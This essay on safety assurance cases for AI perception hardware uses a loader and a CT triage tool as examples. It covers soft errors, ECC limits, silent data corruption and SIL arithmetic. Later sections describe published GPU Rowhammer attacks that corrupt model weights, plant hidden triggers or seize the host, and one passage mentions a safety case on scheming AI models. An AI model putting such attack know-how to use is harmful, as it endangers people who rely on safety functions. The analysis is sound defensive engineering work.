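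Timing evidence should come from the computer that will go into service, measured on a hot day with full logging and every other program running. A chip that slows itself down to avoid overheating could run slower in service than it did in a cool laboratory. When a result is late, a timeout stops the loader, but in the CT tool it can only produce a warning that someone has to act on.

Supposedly independent channels are vulnerable to common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several of them together. Engineers can look for shared power supplies, clocks, cooling and firmware, and cut or disturb each one to see what fails. Two loader computers with the same type of chip could share a design flaw that this test would miss. In the hospital, the independent channel is the radiologist who reads the ordinary queue. If the tool's server also delivers images to the radiologist's screen, one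 crash could disrupt both the tool and the radiologist's work.

To show that deployed and tested hardware give the same outputs, engineers should compare the results image by image rather than by overall accuracy, because two computers could each miss 1% of people but miss different ones. The results need not match to the last digit, since a healthy chip may add numbers in a different order, but the case should state in advance how much they may differ. At 10 images per second, the loader's 1,000 images take 100 seconds, so a mechanic could repeat the test at every service. If a new circuit board changed some detections on these images, the test would show that the assumption was false. The assumption would also be false if a fault or trojan affected only images outside the reference set, but the test would not detect this.

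### One line of the loader's case, before and after

The crude version of the loader's case covered all of this with one assumption, that every loader sold runs the tested model and gives the same results as in the trials.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for autonomous systems, would call the step behind this line a substitution, which replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent one. The manufacturer tested a few trial loaders and drew a conclusion about every loader it sells. A side claim has to justify treating the trial loaders and the sold loaders as equivalent. Authors often omit side claims from an outline for brevity, but a real case needs them.

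With the side claim written out, and with invented evidence, the line becomes:

- Side claim: a loader as sold detects people as the trial loaders did.
- Parts, firmware and configuration: the loader checks them at each start. Evidence: supplier records, and tests in which it refused to reverse with altered firmware, altered settings or an unapproved memory module.
- Weights: ECC corrects single bit flips, and a checksum runs every minute. Evidence: tests with deliberate flips.
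- Arithmetic: the memory supplier has provided a failure rate, but the accelerator supplier has not. Open.
- Timing: the brakes come on if no result arrives within 500 milliseconds. Evidence: tests with a stalled computer.
- Independence: one computer does all the detection, so the case claims no independent channel.
- Same outputs: each loader processes the 1,000 reference images before delivery. Evidence: the stored results.

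The timing entry can now be checked against the original argument, in which the model detects a person at 8 metres and the loader stops within 5. Suppose the 5 metres include the 200 milliseconds that the computer took in the trials. If the computer stalls and the brakes come on after 500 milliseconds instead, the loader travels another 83 centimetres and stops about 2.2 metres from the person. The claim still holds in that case, but it fails if the accelerator returns a result on time that wrongly shows an empty yard. That danger appears only in the open entry for arithmetic.

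Suppose that in the second year of production the board supplier switches to cheaper memory without ECC. With the original wording, an engineer could argue nothing had changed, since the loader still runs the tested model. With the new wording, the configuration check fails at the factory. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues distinguish a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to believe a claim is false, from an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to doubt it. If a loader hit a dummy, that would be a rebutting defeater for the claim that it stops in time. The new memory is an undercutting defeater, because the old trials may no longer apply to the new loaders.

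The longer version looks weaker because it states a gap that the shorter one left out. The manufacturer can close the gap by getting data on the AI accelerator or adding a monitor channel, or it can make a weaker claim about the automatic brakes.

### Could the chip maker supply the missing evidence?

AI developers face a similar request from their customers. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that developers should supply a component safety justification with each model. The company that builds the model into a product would then know what the developer claims about it and under which conditions.

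They reached this view by considering an invented robot maker that wanted to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind had published a safety case on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. The robot maker could not build on that safety case. It covered only use inside Google and relied on Google's own oversight, which customers don't get when they buy the model. Outside reviewers had taken its threshold for severe harm to be more than $1 billion, whereas the robot maker's limit was $10 million. Some defeaters also remained unresolved. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) adds that reviewers need a description of what the assured system includes, such as whether "AI model" means only the language model or also its tools and guardrails. A reviewer of the CT tool would likewise have to ask whether "the tool"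 includes the server.

Barrett and colleagues want the justification to contain the component's conditions of use, an analysis of how it can fail or be attacked, and test results for an identified configuration. Their precedents include the safety manual that comes with components built to IEC 61508, and similar documents for cars and railways.

A chip maker could provide much of this. It could set limits on temperature and voltage, require ECC to be on and debug ports to be closed, and publish known design errors. It could also give failure rates and diagnostic coverage for the accelerator, which the loader's case lacks. Secrecy is an obstacle. A research report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, FAA (2017), noted that the development data of off-the-shelf components remain proprietary, so reviewers can't examine them to the level that certification authorities expect. But an independent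 assessor could inspect the circuit diagrams in confidence and confirm the published figures, so the loader manufacturer wouldn't need to see the diagrams.

Attacks are harder to cover. A chip maker can describe the weaknesses it knows about at publication, but a loader may work for many years afterward, so the maker would have to keep the document up to date. The maker also can't vouch for what a distributor or repair shop does to a chip after delivery.

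Such a justification could therefore support the loader's assumptions about genuine parts, firmware and arithmetic, and give limits that help with timing. The loader manufacturer would still have to protect the weights, show that separate channels are independent and compare the installed computer with the tested one, because these depend on its own design. The manufacturer can refuse to buy chips that come without a justification. The maker of the CT tool buys no chips, so it would have to include the justification in the minimum hardware it specifies to hospitals. If the tool runs in the cloud, the provider would also have to disclose which chips it uses.

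## Accidental hardware errors and how they enter the calculation

The example loader's assurance case still has one open entry, the accelerator's rate of calculation errors, because nobody has given the manufacturer that figure. Safety engineers can convert such a rate into an integrity level with a standard one-line formula, but reliable rates are much harder to find for a commercial AI chip than for a relay or a pressure sensor.

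### Where the errors come from

Cosmic rays that strike the upper atmosphere produce neutrons. At sea level, about 13 of them cross each square centimetre every hour, according to *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022). Nearly all pass through a chip without effect, but occasionally one releases enough charge in the silicon to flip a stored bit or send a false pulse through a circuit. This usually does no lasting damage to the chip. A flipped bit in an intermediate result is overwritten when the model processes the next image, but one in a weight stays until the software reloads the model.

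Neutrons cause more hardware errors at altitude, where there are more of them. *Assessment of Radiation-Induced Soft Error on Unmanned Surface Vehicles*, a study of an object detector for crewless boats, gives a silent-error rate of 34.3 FIT at sea level and 308.6 FIT at Lake Titicaca, about 3,800 metres up. One FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation, so these rates are 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ and 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If every such error were dangerous, the altitude alone would move the detector from the SIL 3 band to the SIL 2 band. A manufacturer that sells loaders to mines in the Andes shouldn't rely on a sea-level figure.

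Other errors start in the chip itself. A chip with a slightly flawed transistor can pass the factory's tests and still compute wrong results for certain numbers. Ageing has a similar effect. Meta (2025), which runs a very large fleet of AI hardware, warns that a device may begin to fail computational checks only after months of use. Heat and low voltage make errors more likely because they slow the transistors. If a signal arrives after the clock tick, the circuit stores the wrong value.

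Most causes of accidental hardware errors are more severe on a loader than on a server. The computer sits near a hot engine, the starter motor pulls the supply voltage down, and the circuit board warms and cools each working day. Vibration seldom flips a bit directly, but it cracks solder joints and loosens connectors, and a poor contact can corrupt data moving between chips. Embedded chips may also have less protection. *AFarePart* (2025) attributes frequent low-order bit errors in low-power systems to reduced error-correction circuitry and aggressive voltage cuts.

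The CT tool's server normally has air conditioning and stable power, so the main concerns are manufacturing defects and ageing. The scanner adds little risk because its X-rays have too little energy to release neutrons and the server is usually in another room. A computer built into the scanner is at greater risk because scattered X-rays slowly degrade its transistors and the X-ray generator produces electrical noise.

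### What ECC corrects and what it misses

ECC memory typically adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data. Each check bit records whether a particular group of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s, and the groups overlap so that every bit belongs to a different combination of them. When the chip reads the data, it repeats the checks. If one bit has flipped, the combination of failed checks identifies it, and the chip flips it back. If two bits have flipped, the combination matches no single bit, so the chip reports an error it can't correct. Three flips can produce the same combination as a single flip, in which case the chip flips a correct bit and passes on wrong data.

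After a double flip, recent Nvidia data-centre graphics chips (GPUs) replace the faulty row of memory with a spare, and some models also stop the program that was using the faulty row, according to *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025). The study covered 855 days of error logs from a US research computer with 1,168 GPUs. Memory went over 30 times longer between errors than the rest of the GPU hardware. But the logs omit single flips, which ECC corrects automatically, and cannot include errors that the hardware did not detect.

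ECC protects stored data but doesn't check whether the multiplication that produced the data was right. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes how such an error arises in Nvidia's H100. A particle flips one bit of a running sum inside the arithmetic circuits, which no check covers, and the chip then writes the wrong sum into ECC-protected memory, which preserves it. *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (2024) likewise treats logic and its small internal storage cells as the exposed part of an embedded accelerator. When Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues put GPUs in a neutron beam, ECC could cut the overall error rate about tenfold but did nothing about errors from unprotected units. In the loader's case, evidence that ECC is active therefore supports the assumption about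 stored weights but provides almost no support for assumptions about arithmetic.

### Wrong answers without a warning

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the results of hardware faults into four categories: the output is unchanged, the hardware corrects the error, the hardware detects the error but can't correct it, or the output is wrong and the hardware doesn't detect it. In the last category, silent data corruption, a loader receives no error signal that could trigger its brakes.

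The first large reports came from data centres and concerned ordinary processors. Google and Meta both described machines that miscalculated without any sign of trouble. According to VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors*, Meta had seen hundreds of cases, put the rate at one in a thousand devices, and blamed the silicon rather than cosmic rays. In 2025 Meta again reported about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for older radiation-type bit flips. It stated no time period, so an engineer can't convert the figure into an hourly rate.

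Recent measurements on AI accelerators come mostly from training large language models, where thousands of GPUs work on one calculation and a single faulty one can spoil it. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, list 678 unexpected interruptions of a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Of these, 37 (5.5%) involved silent corruption or other numerical problems, and Meta traced all 37 to seven servers. At the usual eight GPUs per server, that is slightly fewer than two servers in a thousand. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters, out of two trillion, suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

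*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a GPU that miscalculated only with one type of data, and not every time. ByteDance's engineers needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the faulty machines. A mechanic who runs the loader's 1,000 reference images for 100 seconds could easily miss such a fault. Changing suppliers can also bring new faults. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that when Meta added AMD's MI350X accelerators to a fleet that had used only Nvidia's, silent corruption was among the new failure modes it had to resolve.

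These errors cluster in a few bad machines, so an average is misleading. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) compared faulty machines with healthy ones and found that the degree of corruption varied among the faulty ones. Suppose 1,000 hospitals have one server each, and one of those servers has a defect that gives the wrong priority to one CT scan in a thousand. Averaged over all the servers, that is one scan in a million, which is right at the limit in the illustrated tool's assurance case. But if the hospital with the defective server scans 50 heads a day, it would get a wrong priority about every 20 days, while the other 999 hospitals would get none.

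No comparable fleet data exist for embedded chips in loaders, so the evidence comes from particle beams, which deliver thousands of years of natural radiation exposure in hours. In *Evaluation of Single Event Effect on RK3588 Neural Processing Unit*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) exposed an embedded AI chip to 8.25 billion neutrons per square centimetre and counted 14,018 errors. Nearly all of them changed recognition accuracy or processing time, sometimes for the better, and a few froze or crashed the system. At the sea-level rate of 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour, the same exposure would take 635 million hours, which gives one error per 45,000 hours, or 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. This conversion is rough because it assumes that the beam and sea-level figures cover neutrons of the same energies. Most errors do not make the system miss a person, so the rate of dangerous errors is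 lower.

### Why most bit flips do nothing and a few ruin the model

The effect of a flipped bit depends on how much it changes the number. A neural network adds up thousands of small products, so a slightly wrong weight usually has little effect on the sum. Many networks also set negative intermediate results to zero, which removes some errors altogether, and the final step only picks the highest score or checks whether a score exceeds a threshold.

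In a 16-bit floating-point number, the first bit is the sign, the next five hold the exponent, and the last ten hold the fraction. The chip subtracts 15 from the stored exponent to get a power of two. A weight of 0.03125 has the exponent bits 01010, which is 10 in decimal, so the weight is 2⁻⁵.

| Flipped bit | Sign, exponent, fraction | New value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01010 0000000000 | 0.03125 |
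| Lowest fraction bit | 0 01010 0000000001 | 0.03128 |
| Sign | 1 01010 0000000000 | −0.03125 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0 01011 0000000000 | 0.0625 |
| Highest exponent bit | 0 11010 0000000000 | 2,048 |

The last flip changes the exponent from 10 to 26, which multiplies the weight by 65,536. With an input of 0.5, the weight's contribution to the sum rises from about 0.016 to 1,024, which far outweighs the neuron's other inputs. The corrupted weight stays in memory, so the error recurs with every image.

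The effect of a flip also depends on the starting value. If the weight had been between 1 and 2, the same flip would have produced infinity or "not a number" (NaN), special values that software can easily check for. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) showed this dependence in *TreeFI* by injecting about 9.4 million single flips into the values passing between the layers of a small image classifier. Flips in the highest exponent bit were among the most likely to change the answer, especially in the early layers, but for some starting values they did little or nothing. Their sampling method reproduced the full results to within one percentage point using 34,934 flips, which took 28 minutes, so a manufacturer could repeat the test for every new version of its model.

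Biases are more sensitive to errors than weights. A bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its sum, so an error there affects the whole neuron, whereas an error in a weight affects only one input. *ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) gives this explanation for five image classifiers in which biases made up only 1% to 5% of the parameters. In vision transformers, a newer type of image model, the lowest bit of each weight matters so little that *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters against Bit-flip Faults* (Baradaran, 2025) replaces it with a check bit. When the check fails, the method sets the weight to zero, which does little harm because most weights in these models are close to zero.

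Many embedded chips store weights as eight-bit integers, which limits the damage a bit flip can do. A flip can change a weight of 3 to 67 or −125, but the result always stays between −128 and 127. Flips in the high-order and sign bits still do the most harm, as *RAPID-DNN* (2026) notes. Running sums need a larger range, so they usually have 32 bits. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) found that 32-bit biases and sums were more sensitive to faults than the eight-bit parts. With enough flips, accuracy fell to 10%, the same as random guessing among ten classes.

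All these studies flip bits in software, generally one bit per damaged number, but real faults are more complex. Tung and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, simulated permanent defects in the circuits of a data-centre GPU and examined 600 million corrupted values. About half had become zero. Of the rest, excluding special values, fewer than 40% differed from the correct value by a single bit. The damage also came in regular patterns, because GPUs process work in groups of 32 and one fault in shared circuitry can affect a whole group. For a person detector, a block of zeros could be worse than a wildly wrong number, since it can erase what earlier layers detected in that part of the image. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found that injecting complex faults into YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, made it miss objects at a rate close to that in the neutron beam and 8.66 times the rate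 from single-bit flips.

### From an error rate to an integrity level

For a safety function, only dangerous failures count. If a neutron makes the loader detect a person who isn't there, the loader stops unnecessarily, which is not a dangerous failure. If 9% (an invented figure) of the embedded chip's 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ errors per hour could hide a real person, the dangerous failure rate is about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

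Diagnostic coverage then reduces this rate:

undetected dangerous failure rate = dangerous failure rate × (1 − diagnostic coverage)

With 99% coverage, the rate of undetected dangerous errors is 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, in the SIL 3 band. With 90% coverage, it is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, in the SIL 2 band. The loader's case requires less than one undetected error in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the checks would have to catch more than 95% of dangerous errors. The band applies to the whole braking function, so the camera and the brakes also use up part of the allowance.

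The formula also assumes that a detected failure is harmless, which is true of the loader if it can stop in time. The CT tool has no safe state, so its manufacturer has to count how often the tool is unavailable as well as how often it makes undetected errors.

A second computer can lower the rate further if the loader stops whenever either one detects a person. Both then have to fail before the loader hits anyone. Let λ be the undetected dangerous failure rate of each computer, T the time between full tests, and β the share of failures that strike both at once, known as the common-cause factor. The rate at which both are out of action is roughly:

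βλ + (1 − β)²λ²T

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers cases where one computer fails by chance and the other fails before anyone has tested the first. With 90% coverage, λ is 2 × 10⁻⁷. If a mechanic tests both computers once a year (8,760 hours) and β is 10%, shared causes contribute 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour and chance double failures only 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. If β were 1%, the total would drop to about 2.3 × 10⁻⁹, another integrity level better. Double failures are too rare to measure, so engineers usually estimate β from a checklist that gives credit for measures such as separate power supplies and different designs. Two identical chips from the same batch, in the same hot cabin, deserve little credit.

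### The numbers that buyers of AI chips don't have

The neutron-induced error rate is the easiest input to measure, but measuring it requires a beam and the exact chip. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026) reports rates that apply only to the system and procedure it tested, a single model processing ten images, and that don't capture variation between devices. The rate of manufacturing defects is less well known. Data-centre operators have figures because they test their machines constantly, but nobody has published equivalent figures for chips that spend ten years on a loader. Some defects are also hard to classify under IEC 61508, which, as Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *From bits to atoms*, deals with random hardware failures and systematic software faults. A defect that gives the same wrong answer to the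 same numbers every time doesn't behave like a random failure, even if chance decided which chip got it.

Estimates of the share of errors that are dangerous vary widely. In a neutron test of an embedded chip with an AI accelerator, *Single Event Effects Assessment of UltraScale+ MPSoC Systems under Atmospheric Radiation* (2023) calculated a mean time to failure of 4 months at 40,000 feet, or 87 months after excluding errors that left the classification unchanged. Only about 5% of the failures therefore changed the classification. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found up to 61% on GPUs. The two studies used different chips, models and counting methods, and a loader manufacturer has no obvious reason to prefer either figure. Each new version of the model can also change the share.

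Coverage may be the most doubtful input. In Tung and colleagues' simulations, about 28,000 faults caused a reported error or a hang, which a timeout would catch, and about 25,000 caused silent corruption. About 53% of the faults that had any effect were therefore detectable, and ISO 13849 classes coverage below 60% as none. The simulations tested only certain circuits and don't show which errors would be dangerous, but they don't support assuming 90% coverage, let alone 99%. Checking for infinities and NaNs would help little, because they made up only 1.01% of the corrupted values. Tung and colleagues also withheld the product's name, so buyers can't tell whether the results apply to the chip in their machine.

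Extra checks can raise coverage, but they can also cause false alarms. Cano-Páez and colleagues trained a small second network to recognise suspicious outputs of the first. It caught 91% to 95% of the wrong classifications caused by single flips and raised false alarms on 2.6% to 12% of correct ones. At 10 images per second, even the 2.6% rate would mean a false alarm about every four seconds. The researchers suggest reloading the weights and repeating the calculation after an alarm. This would disrupt a loader less than constant braking, provided the repeat fits into its 500 milliseconds.

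With the 53% figure, the loader's open entry could at least contain a number:

- Arithmetic: assumed dangerous error rate 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, from a beam test of a similar chip and an assumed dangerous share of 9%. Assumed coverage 53%, from a simulation of a different chip. Result 9.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour against a limit of 10⁻⁷. Not met.

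## Deliberate tampering and why it has no failure rate

The loader's assurance case now has a figure for accidental calculation errors, though it doesn't meet the limit. There is still no figure for deliberate hardware tampering, and neutron beam testing can't produce one, because the frequency of attacks depends on who can reach the hardware, what they would gain and which methods others have already published.

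### Who can reach the hardware

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Public evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware trojan | A role in designing or making the chip | Laboratory only |
| Counterfeit part | A place in the distribution chain | Common in the field |
| Altered firmware | An update channel, a service port or administrator rights | In the field, mostly on ordinary computers |
| Tampering during maintenance | The machine itself, for minutes or hours | In the field for engine computers; otherwise mostly laboratory |
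| Other software on the same chip | Permission to run an ordinary program | Laboratory only |

University researchers have built working trojans into test chips, but nobody has publicly documented one in a commercial AI accelerator. This is at most weak evidence that none exist, because trojans can be very hard to detect.

Counterfeits are much more common. In 2012 a US Senate committee reported about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit parts in the military supply chain. The seller usually wants money and isn't trying to cause an accident. A typical counterfeit is a used chip with a new label, which fails the way worn chips do. Statistics therefore describe counterfeits better than any other kind of tampering. A loader manufacturer can test a sample from each delivery, estimate the share of fakes, and either reject the delivery or assume a higher failure rate.

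Attackers have also altered firmware in the field. In 2018 the security company ESET found LoJax, spyware installed in a computer's start-up firmware, where it survived replacement of the hard disk. A loader's vision computer also has start-up firmware, which an attacker might reach through the update channel or the service port.

Maintenance gives someone time alone with the machine. Workshops already sell altered engine software for tractors and lorries, to raise power or switch off emission controls. An owner tired of false stops would have a similar motive to make the person detection less sensitive, without wishing anyone harm. The more elaborate physical attacks come from laboratories. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, mention a team that took control of computers by plugging in a malicious device, and a researcher who bypassed a computer's security checks by rewriting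 the firmware behind its Thunderbolt port. Lasers can also flip bits, but Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, point out that this requires special equipment and opening the chip.

An attacker who works through other software on the same chip needs no tools or administrator rights. No such attack is known to have occurred in the field, but researchers have made this kind of attack far more effective in just over a year.

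### From eight bit flips to control of the computer

Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. If a program accesses one row very rapidly, charge leaks from nearby rows and some of their bits flip. This effect, called Rowhammer, is a security problem because the nearby rows may hold another program's data, which the first program has no permission to change. Researchers first demonstrated it in 2014, according to The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025), and for a decade studied it mostly in computers' main memory.

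In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first such flips on a separate graphics card, Nvidia's RTX A6000. With ECC off, they found eight flips and tried four of them on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two of the four hit the highest exponent bit, which turned a weight of 0.03125 into 2,048 in the earlier example. Either of these could cut the accuracy of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, from 80% to below 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 classes. The other two hit fraction bits and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. All these accuracy figures are the worst results from 50 attempts with each flip.

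A detector that had collapsed like this would fail the loader's test on 1,000 reference images at the next service. A subtler change might pass. Roy and colleagues altered image classifiers in ordinary DDR4 memory so that they gave a chosen wrong answer for about 90% of images with a trigger pattern, while accuracy on normal images stayed above 83%. This worked on three memory chips, although the weak cells are in different places on every chip. Such networks usually score around 90% on the test images, which were tiny pictures of things like cars and birds, so an image-by-image comparison would probably have exposed the change. But a manufacturer can't assume that every hidden trigger will reduce accuracy that much.

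In April 2026 three attacks reached the host, the computer that contains the graphics card. The first two were GeForge and the attack described in *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues. In both, an ordinary program on the GPU could read and change all of the host's memory. The French article *GDDRHammer et GeForge* reports that one team examined 25 cards and that the other found 1,171 bit flips on a consumer card, the RTX 3060. Both attacks required the host's IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can access, to be off. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) reports that it is off by default.

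The third attack, GPUBreach, worked with the IOMMU on. If ECC was off, it gave an ordinary program full administrator control of the host, even on a computer with a single user. This is much more serious for an assurance case than a few wrong weights. In the illustrated loader, the host processor calculates the checksum of the weights, compares the configuration with the approved one and sends results to the brake controller. An attacker who controls the host can falsify all three, so several of the seven hardware assumptions would fail together.

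GPUBreach also caused damage that a checksum of the weights can't detect. Lin and colleagues changed one instruction in Nvidia's math library while it was in GPU memory. The accuracy of the image models fell from as much as 80% to zero, though their weights were unchanged.

Up to this point ECC had stopped every Rowhammer attack on GPUs, and Nvidia recommended it as the main defence. News of a stronger attack appeared in August 2026. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested four workstation cards, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, with ECC off. It found between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with about 16 for GPUHammer. Some flips were so close together that ECC could not have corrected them. There were 387 double flips, which ECC can only report, and two triple flips, which it can miscorrect. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the doubles and both triples.

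Those counts show the errors ECC would have had to handle. The team ran the attack against working ECC only on the A6000, because the other three cards were in the cloud and the provider didn't let customers turn ECC on. On the A6000, they recorded 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent miscorrection. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000 to Gain Host* (2026) likewise claims host control only for that card.

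The single silent error was enough to take over the host even with the IOMMU on. Some of the detected errors were also enough when the IOMMU was off, because the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting them. After four days of preparation, the final step took less than two minutes. The loader's calculation treats detected errors as harmless. At 10 km/h the loader travels only 28 millimetres in 10 milliseconds, but an attacker could use that time to take control of the computer that is supposed to order the stop.

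### How far the limits protect a loader and a hospital server

All the GPU attacks require the attacker to run a program on the same GPU as the victim's data. Their success also depends on the GPU's memory. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips when they tried GPUThor on one gigabyte of memory in each of several other cards, including the A10, newer cards of Nvidia's Ada generation and the A30, which has the stacked memory (HBM) common in data centres. They couldn't tell whether these cards are immune or only have countermeasures that a more sophisticated attack would overcome.

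The first limit protects the loader well as long as its vision computer runs only the manufacturer's software. An attacker would have to get a program onto the computer through an update or the service port, and somebody who can do that may be able to replace the weights directly. Rowhammer would still help an attacker if the computer accepts only signed weights, because Rowhammer changes the weights after the signature check.

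The second limit is less clear. Embedded AI chips usually have low-power memory (LPDDR), which the processor and accelerator share, so results from graphics cards don't transfer directly. But researchers had already flipped bits in LPDDR, in one case from the graphics unit of a phone chip. Nvidia's advice to enable ECC also covers its embedded Jetson systems, according to Slashdot's *NVIDIA Warns Its High-End GPUs May Be Vulnerable to Rowhammer Attacks*.

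The loader's protection therefore depends mainly on keeping outside code off the vision computer. If the manufacturer later let a fleet-management company install an app on that computer, the attacker's main obstacle would be gone, even though the braking software and its test results hadn't changed. A built-in web browser could have the same effect, since researchers have triggered Rowhammer in main memory from a script on a web page.

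A hospital that runs the CT tool on a dedicated server is in a similar position to the loader's owner, but an attacker has more ways to get in. The server is on a network, several people have accounts, and suppliers may log in remotely. An intruder with a limited account could try to use the GPU to gain full control of the server.

On a shared imaging platform, models from several companies may run in turn on one GPU. Each company then already has the access the attack requires. An intruder in one company's update system would have the same access, so the attack could happen even if every company is honest.

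Hardware varies most in the cloud, where Lin and colleagues found two providers that offered A6000 or A4000 cards with ECC off by default. A tool on a data-centre card with HBM would be safer on present evidence. Some data-centre cards can also divide their memory among customers. The GPUHammer researchers expected this to block attacks on another customer's data, but the GPUBreach researchers list its effect on their attack as unknown. The server's main memory is a separate concern, because researchers quoted by The Hacker News showed that the error correction built into DDR5 chips does not stop Rowhammer. The maker of the CT tool should therefore specify the type of GPU memory, active ECC and exclusive use of the GPU in its minimum hardware requirements.

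An attacker could also use Rowhammer to keep a server out of action. An uncorrectable error on the A6000 stops every program on the card until someone resets it. At about one error per hour of running time and 18 minutes per recovery, the server would be unavailable for about five and a half hours a day. The illustrated loader would brake each time, which is annoying but safe. During those hours, the CT tool would leave scans in their ordinary order.

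Some commentators doubt that any of this will happen outside a laboratory. Sims, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, noted before GPUThor that nobody had reported Rowhammer in the wild. Root (2026), in *GPUThor*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, calls the newer attack "largely theoretical". That is fair for a loader that runs no outside code, but less convincing for a shared server, where ordinary programs routinely run on an A6000. Even there, a criminal who wants to disrupt a hospital has easier methods, such as ransomware, so Rowhammer is unlikely to be a hospital's first concern.

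### What a failure rate leaves out

An accidental flip in a 16-bit weight hits the highest exponent bit one time in 16 on average, but an attacker can keep trying until a flip hits that bit. In the GPUHammer tests, eight attempts with a suitable flip were enough, on average, to destroy more than 99% of a model's accuracy. The 9% share of dangerous errors used in the loader's calculation might be reasonable for errors caused by neutrons, but an attacker would aim for 100%. Diagnostic coverage has the same weakness, because if the checks catch 99% of random errors, an attacker will look for one of the 1% they miss.

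Protection designed for accidents can also run out. Under attack, one section of the A6000's memory used up its spare rows within 18 hours.

A failure rate is also useful only if the future resembles the past. In the spring of 2026, GPUBreach listed active ECC as a condition that stopped its attack. By the end of August, ECC no longer guaranteed protection, although the cards in service had not changed. With ECC off, the time to take over a computer with an A6000 fell from about 22 hours with GPUHammer to about one minute with GPUThor. A hospital could have run the card for years without a fault and had no warning of either change. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb about failure-free hours doesn't help when somebody can publish a better attack at any time.

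The damage to a calculation is greatest when the design has two channels. Suppose each channel fails to detect a person once in a thousand demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the loader needs to brake. If the channels fail independently, both fail together with a probability of 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. Now suppose there is also a probability c that someone has compromised both channels. With p for the failure probability of one channel, the total is:

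c + (1 − c)p²

If c is 10⁻⁴, the total is 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, about a hundred times worse than before. Making each channel ten times as reliable would hardly help, because p² would fall to 10⁻⁸ but the total would still be about 10⁻⁴. In the calculation for accidental errors, by contrast, the contribution of the common-cause factor β shrinks as the hardware improves, because β is a share of the hardware's own failures.

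The figure of 10⁻⁴ is invented, and it could stand for very different events. In a fleet of 10,000 loaders that each face the same number of demands, it could mean that one loader spends the whole year with both channels disabled. It could also mean a 1% chance that a malicious update disables both channels in all 10,000 loaders for three and a half days. The average is the same, but a manufacturer would prepare quite differently for one dangerous machine at one site than for dangerous machines at every site at once.

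### Ratings, conditions and bounds

Engineers disagree about what to write in the assurance case instead of a failure rate. One option is to rate how easily someone could carry out the attack, as FDA recommended in 2023. The IEC 62443 standards similarly define four security levels by the attacker's skill, means and motivation, from casual misuse to attacks by specialists with extensive resources. An assessor can check much of what goes into these ratings, such as whether working attack code is public.

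But a rating such as "difficult" isn't a number, so it can't be added to a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour in the SIL calculation. Ratings also go out of date. Before GPUThor, an assessor would reasonably have called Rowhammer on an A6000 with ECC very difficult. Once attack code is published, less skilled people can repeat what specialists worked out. The GPUBreach researchers have released their code, and Lin and colleagues have promised to release the code for GPUThor. A case that uses ratings should therefore name the person who will revise them.

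A second option is to make the numerical claim conditional. For the loader it could read: "If the vision computer runs only the assessed firmware and software, undetected dangerous errors occur less than once in 10 million hours." The failure rate then covers accidental failures only, and separate security evidence has to support the condition. This suits the Machinery Regulation, which sets no permitted rate for attacks.

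Conditional claims fit well with security-informed safety, an approach in which engineers treat attacks as possible defeaters of a safety claim. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "this safety is not that safety"), describes a self-driving car whose safety case includes the claim that every identified hazard has been dealt with. An attacker defeats that claim by getting past the signature check on updates and installing software that changes the car's perception thresholds.

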